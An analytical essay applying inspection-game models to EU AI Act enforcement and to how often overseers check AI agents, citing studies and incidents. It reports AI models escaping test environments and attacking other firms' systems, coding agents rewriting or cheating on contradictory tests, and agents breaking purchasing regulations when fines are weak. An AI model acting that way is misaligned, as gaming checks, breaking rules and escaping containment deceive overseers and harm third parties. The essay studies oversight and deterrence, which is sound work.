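The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. *KI-Angriffe* reported in October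 that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had since named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office was still analysing the first replies, and that Virkkunen mentioned formal investigations as a possible next step. An open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urged EU leaders to move on to model evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

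By early December, no evaluation or fine under these rules had been publicly reported. The Commission has so far only asked companies for information, the form of inspection that takes the least effort. Four months is too short to show whether it inspects less when companies comply, and the fine ceilings have not changed, so the record cannot be used to test the result that harsher penalties need not reduce violations.

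### Too few inspectors

The unit that supervises the most advanced models has 36 people according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and 37 according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The AI Office as a whole has about 145 staff, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, which estimates that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 additional people would begin monitoring AI companies, but this may be the same team counted differently.

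A shortage of staff matters because the equilibrium assumes that the regulator can inspect at the rate g/p. If it can inspect only 30% of developers, like the police who could inspect only 30% of drivers, every developer violates at a penalty of 6, and violations fall only once the penalty exceeds about 16.7. If the regulator can't commit to an inspection rate in advance, violations then fall to 50% instead of zero.

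| Penalty | Capacity | Violation rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 6 | 90% | 50% | 83% |
| 25 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 25 | 90% | 50% | 20% |

At a penalty of 6, hiring enough inspectors halves the violation rate, and so does raising the penalty to 25 without hiring anyone. Doing both reduces it no further. So if the AI Office is badly understaffed, higher fines could reduce violations, but only until the fines are high enough that the office can inspect at the rate they require.

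### What changes the Commission's own payoffs

In equilibrium the violation rate is k/r, so the parts of the AI Act that affect k or r should matter more than the fine ceilings.

| Feature | What it changes | Predicted effect on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fine ceiling | p | None, once the penalty exceeds the gain and staff suffice |
| Power to withdraw a model | p | None, on the same conditions |
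| Duty to supply documents and access | Lowers k | Fewer |
| Complaint and whistleblower tools | Lower k by showing where to look | Fewer |
| More staff | Lowers k if each extra inspection costs more than the last | Fewer |

Some of the Act's fines lower k, the cost of inspection, by pressing companies to assemble much of the evidence themselves. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The ceiling is 3%, the same as for breaking the safety rules, so a company cannot limit its fine by obstructing the inspection.

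This only works if officials can tell whether the answers are true. The open letter objects that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and it asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission's November questions also covered reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, k is rising, and so is the equilibrium violation rate, regardless of the fine.

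AI Office officials gain nothing directly from a larger fine, unlike an inspector who keeps part of it. As with antitrust fines, the money normally goes into the general EU budget, where it reduces what member states pay in.

Their stake could even be negative, because large fines on American companies bring political backlash. Soares (2026) recalls in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. A company facing a larger fine also has more reason to go to court, and the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase any fine under Article 101.

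Some lawyers already argue that the Act covers only models on the market, not models still in testing. A Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Act does apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. If the court disagreed, the Commission would have wasted its time on the case. An inspector who expects such losses to grow with the fine will need a higher violation rate before inspecting is worthwhile, as with the police officer who dislikes harsh penalties.

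### Laws that fix an audit schedule

Some laws set the inspection rate directly. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. India's data protection rules already require annual audits of large holders of personal data, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of how often such audits would catch a deficiency. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 data safeguards and finds a deficiency in an inspected safeguard 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficient safeguard is 0.8 × 8/20 = 32% in one audit and 1 − 0.68³ = 69% over three annual audits.

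The second figure assumes that the auditor makes a new selection of controls each year. If the auditor checked the same eight every year, the other twelve would never be audited, and the chance of catching a given deficiency in three years would be only about 40%.

With an inspection rate fixed at 32%, a violation in the running example has an average payoff of 3.1 at a penalty of 6 and −3 at a penalty of 25. The higher penalty therefore stops violations, because inspections continue at the same rate even if everyone complied the year before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* nevertheless ranks detection above penalties. In its formula, a company complies if the cost of complying is less than ρ(F + L), where ρ is the chance of detection, F the fine and L a further loss from being caught. Doubling ρ doubles the deterrent. Doubling F has a smaller effect because L stays the same,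 but the difference is large only if L is large compared with F.

The book also advises regulators to improve detection or choose better targets rather than hire more auditors. But in its formula, the number of inspected controls matters as much as the detection rate, and there is more room to increase it. Perfect detection would raise the yearly chance of catching a violation from 32% to 40%, while inspecting all 20 controls would raise it to 80%. The advice depends on automated checks being much cheaper than auditors.

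A schedule guarantees that audits happen, but not that they are careful. An auditor who has found nothing for years may start to skim, and if the law does not set the quality of audits, their thoroughness can fall just as the inspection rate does in the basic game. Higher penalties could then make audits more superficial rather than less frequent. Illinois will have no evidence on this until some time after 2028.

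New York's RAISE Act relies more on penalties and reporting. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, $3 million is 0.03% of turnover, a hundredth of the EU ceiling. If skipping a duty saves the company more than that, raising the penalty could reduce violations a great deal. The act also requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, which makes violations easier to find.

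### Models of AI audits

Recent papers have applied inspection games to AI, but none models fines on developers under a law like the AI Act. The closest, *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), models a game between an AI operator and an auditor who checks whether the operator has made a model forget data that it had to delete. The operator complies less thoroughly as the share of data to forget grows, because forgetting makes the model perform worse. In the basic inspection game, by contrast, a larger gain from violating would raise the inspection rate but not the violation rate. The operator in *Governing AI Forgetting* chooses how thoroughly to comply rather than just whether to comply, a choice similar to the continuous ones in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's argument.

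The paper also reports a "penalty saturation effect", presumably meaning that above some level, a harsher penalty no longer changes what the operator does. It finds this effect both in the operator's response to a given auditor and in equilibrium. That would differ from Tsebelis's mechanism, in which harsher penalties fail to reduce violations only because the inspector adjusts.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an auditor who sets the audit rates first, for a whole population of agents. A harsher penalty can then only help the auditor, who can cut audits in proportion without changing any agent's incentives. In the running example, the audit rate would again fall from 83% to 20%. An auditor who kept the old rate could instead deter more violations, as in Becker's model.

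*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models an AI system that does a task and an auditor that checks the work, and derives the result that harsher penalties need not reduce violations. It presents this result as already established and cites experiments in which people respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

### Where the game fits badly

The basic game assumes that only an inspection can reveal a violation, but violations by AI companies can also come to light in other ways. The public learned of the escapes from test environments because the companies and their victims disclosed them, and Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had heard of some cases from the press. Employees can also report violations confidentially through the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

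Suppose that a quarter of all violations are discovered without an inspection and are always penalized. A violator then expects to pay at least 0.25 × p, where p is the penalty. If p is above 20, this exceeds the gain of 5 from violating, so nobody violates even if the inspector never inspects.

| Penalty | Violation rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 78% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% |

At the lower penalty, violations are more common than the usual 50% because the inspector will hear about some of them anyway and so gains less by inspecting. An inspection now adds a catch for only three quarters of violations, so it breaks even at a violation rate of 5/(0.75 × 10) = 67%. Raising the penalty from 6 to 25 eliminates violations. This seems to me the strongest reason to expect higher fines on AI developers to work.

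This depends on fines following exposure. If only half of the exposed violations led to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed 40. So far, the AI Office has responded to the exposed incidents by asking questions. An incident also doesn't prove a violation, since a model can escape from a company that took every precaution the law requires. A company's loss of reputation after an incident doesn't depend on the regulator, so it deters carelessness even if the Commission never fines anyone.

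Companies may also break the rules without deciding to. Virkkunen said that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. Article 101 covers negligence as well as intent, but a negligent company has not weighed g against yp for that violation. A higher fine could still make it spend more on monitoring its agents, and the effect would depend on how much the extra spending improves safety.

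There are also few companies to supervise. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, while X signed only its safety chapter and Meta did not sign. If ten companies need close supervision, a unit of 36 has three or four officials for each. Unlike police deciding whether to stop a passing driver, officials who talk to the same companies every month can learn how each one behaves, and the companies can learn what the Commission tolerates. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which called for active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If so, early fines would take effort to impose but would make later threats believable.

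Finally, AI Office officials earn salaries rather than a reward per catch. The office can evaluate a model only to investigate systemic risks, or when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, and it must first consult a board of member states. Officials following this procedure might keep checking companies even when they comply. The inspection rate would then stay roughly fixed, and higher fines would deter violations as in Becker's model. Over time, though, higher fines could again fail to reduce violations if several years with few detected violations persuaded the Commission to move its inspectors to other work.

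## Penalties for AI systems and how often overseers check them

The European Commission checks AI companies, but those companies and their customers also have to check the AI systems. In this version of the game, the violator is an AI system doing a task for somebody, such as a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software). The inspector, or overseer, is the person or program that checks the result. A violation is a breach of instructions, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes it. The penalty is retraining, withdrawal of the system, or a negative reward during training.

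Suppose that a review costs the overseer 5 and that catching a violation is worth 100, because a hidden fault would do expensive damage later. The system gains 5 from a violation and loses 10 if a review uncovers it. The equilibrium violation rate is then k/r = 5/100 = 5%, and the review rate is g/p = 5/10 = 50%. Doubling the penalty halves the reviews and leaves the violation rate at 5%:

| Per 1,000 tasks | Violations | Reviews | Uncaught violations |
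|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 10, review costs 5 | 50 | 500 | 25 |
| Penalty 20, review costs 5 | 50 | 250 | 38 |
| Penalty 10, review costs 1 | 10 | 500 | 5 |

The violation rate falls when reviews cost the overseer less. If a tool that summarises each change cuts the cost of a review from 5 to 1, the rate falls to 1%, and the overseer still reviews half of the tasks.

A review has costs beyond the reviewer's time. The model in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* adds a cost, f, for raising a false alarm about sound work. If every review of sound work incurs f, perhaps because the review delays a release, the overseer breaks even when xr − (1 − x)f − k = 0, which gives x = (k + f)/(r + f). If f is 20, the equilibrium violation rate is 25/120, or 21%, instead of 5%.

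### Fixed checks and checks that people choose

A harsher penalty does deter violations if the checking rate stays the same when violations become rarer. In a training run, the developer usually decides in advance which outputs a grading program will check. If the program checks a share y of them, complying becomes the better choice once y times the penalty p exceeds the gain g from a violation. With a gain of 5 and 10% of outputs checked, the penalty has to exceed 50. If the checks miss half of the violations, it has to exceed 100. The same condition applies when a program checks a deployed system's work at a set rate.

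The system does not need to know about the penalty during training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* uses the word "incentive" only to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. In its coding experiment, one language model (the solver) writes programs and another (the auditor) looks for bugs. With the default rewards, the solver gets 1 for a correct program, −1 for a faulty one that the auditor catches, and 0.1 for a faulty one that the auditor misses or for declining to answer.

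If the auditor catches half of the faulty programs, submitting a program has a higher expected reward than declining when the program has at least a 38% chance of being correct. One of the alternative reward settings gives −1.8 for a caught fault and −0.2 for a missed one, which raises that threshold to 55%. But if the auditor then caught only 10% of faults, the threshold under the harsher rewards would drop to 34%, and the solver would guess more than it did under the original rewards and catch rate.

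People who use a coding agent at work mostly decide case by case whether to read what it wrote. With the payoffs above, reading is not worth the time if fewer than 5% of tasks contain a violation. A penalty that made violations rarer would therefore lead to fewer reviews, so a harsher penalty may not reduce violations in the end. A firm could avoid this by committing to a review rate, such as a quarter of all outputs, but this works only as long as nobody lowers the rate to save money.

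Another way to keep people reviewing is to plant violations for them to find. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites the economist David Rahman's result that such tests can keep a monitor honest. Suppose a firm hides faults in 3% of tasks, makes them indistinguishable from real ones, and rewards reviewers for finding them. Reviewing is then worthwhile when only about another 2% of tasks contain a real violation, so the system's equilibrium violation rate falls from 5% to about 2%. If the firm plants faults in more than 5% of tasks, reviewing is worthwhile even if the system never misbehaves.

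All of this assumes that the system's choices respond to the penalty, and that the overseer knows the system's payoffs and options. The prospect of being withdrawn may not change how a deployed model behaves. An option that looks harmless can also change the outcome. In a variant of the coding experiment with no auditor, a small reward for declining led the solver to decline 97.5% of the tasks.

### Language models in matching pennies

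Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether language models can play a mixed equilibrium. Six models played Goeree and Holt's matching-pennies game, in which one of the row player's prizes rises but that player's equilibrium strategy stays 50-50. Anyone can download three of them (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and the other three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models made each decision in a new conversation, for hypothetical dollar prizes.

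All six models responded to the size of their own prize when they reasoned before answering. At the largest prize, they chose the option that could win it 95% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 96% for the people in the original experiment. In the column player's role, where the equilibrium odds do depend on the row player's prize, most of the models changed their choices when the prize first rose but hardly changed them when it doubled again.

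In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium odds and then argued for a single option instead of randomizing. For 65 of the 72 versions of the row player's prompt with unequal prizes, Gemma 4 gave the same answer all 40 times. If violations follow the same pattern, a 5% violation rate may mean that a system always violates on one kind of task in twenty and never on the others. An overseer who noticed this could review only that kind of task.

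This is evidence for an own-payoff effect in language models, and it suggests that a higher penalty would reduce their violations. The evidence is indirect because Foster varied a prize, not a penalty, and no inspector was checking for violations.

In Foster's second task, the prompt simply asked the model to choose one option with a stated probability. When the odds were uneven, Claude Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier option. A language model overseer instructed to review 25% of outputs might therefore review none.

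Showing the models their earlier choices did not solve the problem. When told to choose an option one third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. Random draws would have produced that count in about 12 sequences. A reviewer with this habit is easy to exploit, because violations after the third review in a batch go unchecked.

A tool that returns random numbers cut the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. It serves the same purpose as von Stengel's roulette wheel, and an automatic sampling rule should use something like it. The tool helped less in matching pennies, because the models could ignore it. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of the decisions with unequal prizes and kept basing its choices on its own prize. Even when the tool was available, an opponent who had studied the earlier choices of Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron or Gemini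 could earn roughly 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

### What a stated fine or audit does to a model's conduct

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested penalties more directly. Twelve language models acted as the purchasing assistant of a simulated company, under a regulation that called for suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so a violation saved the company $2,400. Some prompts mentioned no fine, and the others described one of three levels of enforcement:

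| Chance of an audit, as the prompt put it | Fine | Audit chance at which the fine cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | $2,400 | 100% |
| "Possible" | $4,800 | 50% |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | 33% |

When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it in every run. It obeyed in 34% of runs with the small, unlikely fine, and in every run with the large, likely fine. Gemma 4's compliance dropped from 100% to 48% with the small fine, while five other models stayed at 100%. Such drops were more common when the prompt described the regulation without an explicit command. With that wording, compliance fell from 93% to 40% for Kimi K2.5 and from 60% to 8% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

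Gemini responded to the size of the fine roughly as Becker's model predicts, because only the larger fines could outweigh the saving, but the model does not explain why a small fine led to more violations than no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they took it as a price. Stating a weak penalty may do harm when a system already treats the rule as binding.

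The experiment cannot show whether the size of the fine or the chance of an audit mattered more, because the two rose together. Each prompt had only 25 runs, so small differences between prompts mean little. The fine also fell on the company and the model lost nothing, so the results concern how a model weighs its user's costs and may not carry over to a threat of retraining.

Evidence of enforcement had a larger effect than a vague probability of it. Grok's compliance under weak enforcement rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt also mentioned that a similar company had paid a fine.

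Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, varied the chance of a check without imposing a fine. They gave five models 20 small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. In half of the 600 runs, a note told the agent that a human auditor would review every change to its files. The note had no statistically significant effect after correction for testing several hypotheses. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

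I would not read this as proof that checks fail to deter. The note raised the stated review rate to 100% but named no penalty, so the agents had no reason to think that y × p was above zero. Some runs also threatened the agent with shutdown, but to put it under pressure, not to punish cheating. The agents may have put passing the tests ahead of following the specification. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, none of seven models cheated in 280 runs.

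Some models hardly respond to their circumstances. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents could read an honest or dishonest message from another agent. Two Claude models never cheated whatever the message, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini nearly always did. By contrast, DeepSeek cheated in 78% of runs when the other agent was silent, 98% after a dishonest message and 45% after an honest one.

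If an AI system violates at a constant rate, its behavior doesn't depend on how often the overseer checks it. In the review example, if the system violates in 65% of cases whatever the overseer does, each review is worth 0.65 × 100 − 5 = 60 on average, and the overseer should review everything. If the system never violates, each review loses 5. A penalty affects these values only if it changes the system itself, as retraining could.

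Other researchers have let language models punish one another in public-goods games, where players decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everybody. Among people, the option of paying to punish others usually sustains contributions. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment. The correlation across 11 models was strong (−0.84), but it does not show which caused which. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a punishment stage slightly reduced contributions. Players in these games do not have to pay for an inspection to find out who deserves punishment, so the results provide little evidence about inspection rates.

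### Whether people check less as they come to trust AI

The best data on whether overseers review less when violations become rarer come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025 the agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The inspection game predicts this pattern, but the data count interventions rather than inspections, so staff may have read just as much and found less to correct.

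The Decoder, reporting on the same research, writes that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps instead of 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching for trouble, so their total checking may not have fallen.

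Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but a user who read every request carefully would also approve 97% if only 3% were bad. Anthropic had a reason to prefer the explanation that users were careless, because it was explaining why it had made an automatic mode the default. The new default does move users closer to fixed checks, because the amount of checking no longer depends on their willingness to do it.

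Smaller studies give a mixed picture of trust:

- *Vibe coding* (2025) describes developers whose trust in AI-written code grew with each successful result. All of them still reviewed the code often, though lightly.
- In the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 65% of code reviewers said they trusted AI-written changes less than human ones at first sight. Reviewers who had seen more AI-written code showed only a slightly smaller gap.
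- In an experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), researchers removed steps from the AI's advice on a plan. People who saw the advice were about seven percentage points less likely to include the missing steps than people who had no advice. How well they checked was unrelated to their confidence in the AI.

The last result gives reason to doubt that trust causes lax checking, since people who doubted the AI missed the gaps too. It also shows that reviews can miss faults, whereas inspections in the basic game always find violations. This makes each review less valuable to the overseer and raises the equilibrium violation rate.

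The effort of checking and the rewards for accuracy may affect how often people check AI output more than trust does. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people rely on AI more when its output takes more effort to check. In a survey of 63 people, *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) found that those who expected a literature-review tool to save them more time were also more willing to trust its unchecked summaries, though the correlation was modest (0.30) and based on stated attitudes. In the experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who earned money for correct answers asked for AI advice less often, followed it less often and made fewer mistakes. Similarly, Rauhut's inspectors checked more when their rewards were higher.

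Overseers also differ a great deal. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers how much independence they gave coding agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. The kind of work should matter more if all developers weighed the cost of a review against the value of catching a problem in the same way. Some of the remaining 70% of the variation may come from individual developers adjusting to the task. When overseers differ this much, a higher penalty could reduce violations even in equilibrium, as it did when inspectors' costs ranged from 2.5 to 5.5.

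### An experiment that trained both sides

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the penalty for an AI system and measured both how often the system broke the rules and how often people checked it. The closest is the coding experiment in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, where both players were versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and each was trained to adapt to the other.

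A controlling program switched between eight sets of rewards for the two players, favouring those that had recently given good results. Over the run, the share of tasks on which the solver submitted a faulty program fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards the share stayed at about 60%, and training the solver without an auditor did not help either. On a separate set of 400 problems, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted faulty programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 84% for a solver trained with simple fixed rewards. Part of this improvement came from the solver declining more often, and it solved fewer of the problems overall.

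This supports adjusting the auditor's rewards along with the solver's, but it does not test the penalty result. Each method had only one main training run, and several rewards changed at once. The controller's estimates barely differed between penalties of 1.8 and 0.4 for a caught fault. Those estimates measured the overall value of the results, which can stay the same while violations and audits both change. A direct test would retrain the same agent under two penalties, let paid reviewers choose which tasks to check, and record the violation and audit rates, as Rauhut and Junker did with students.
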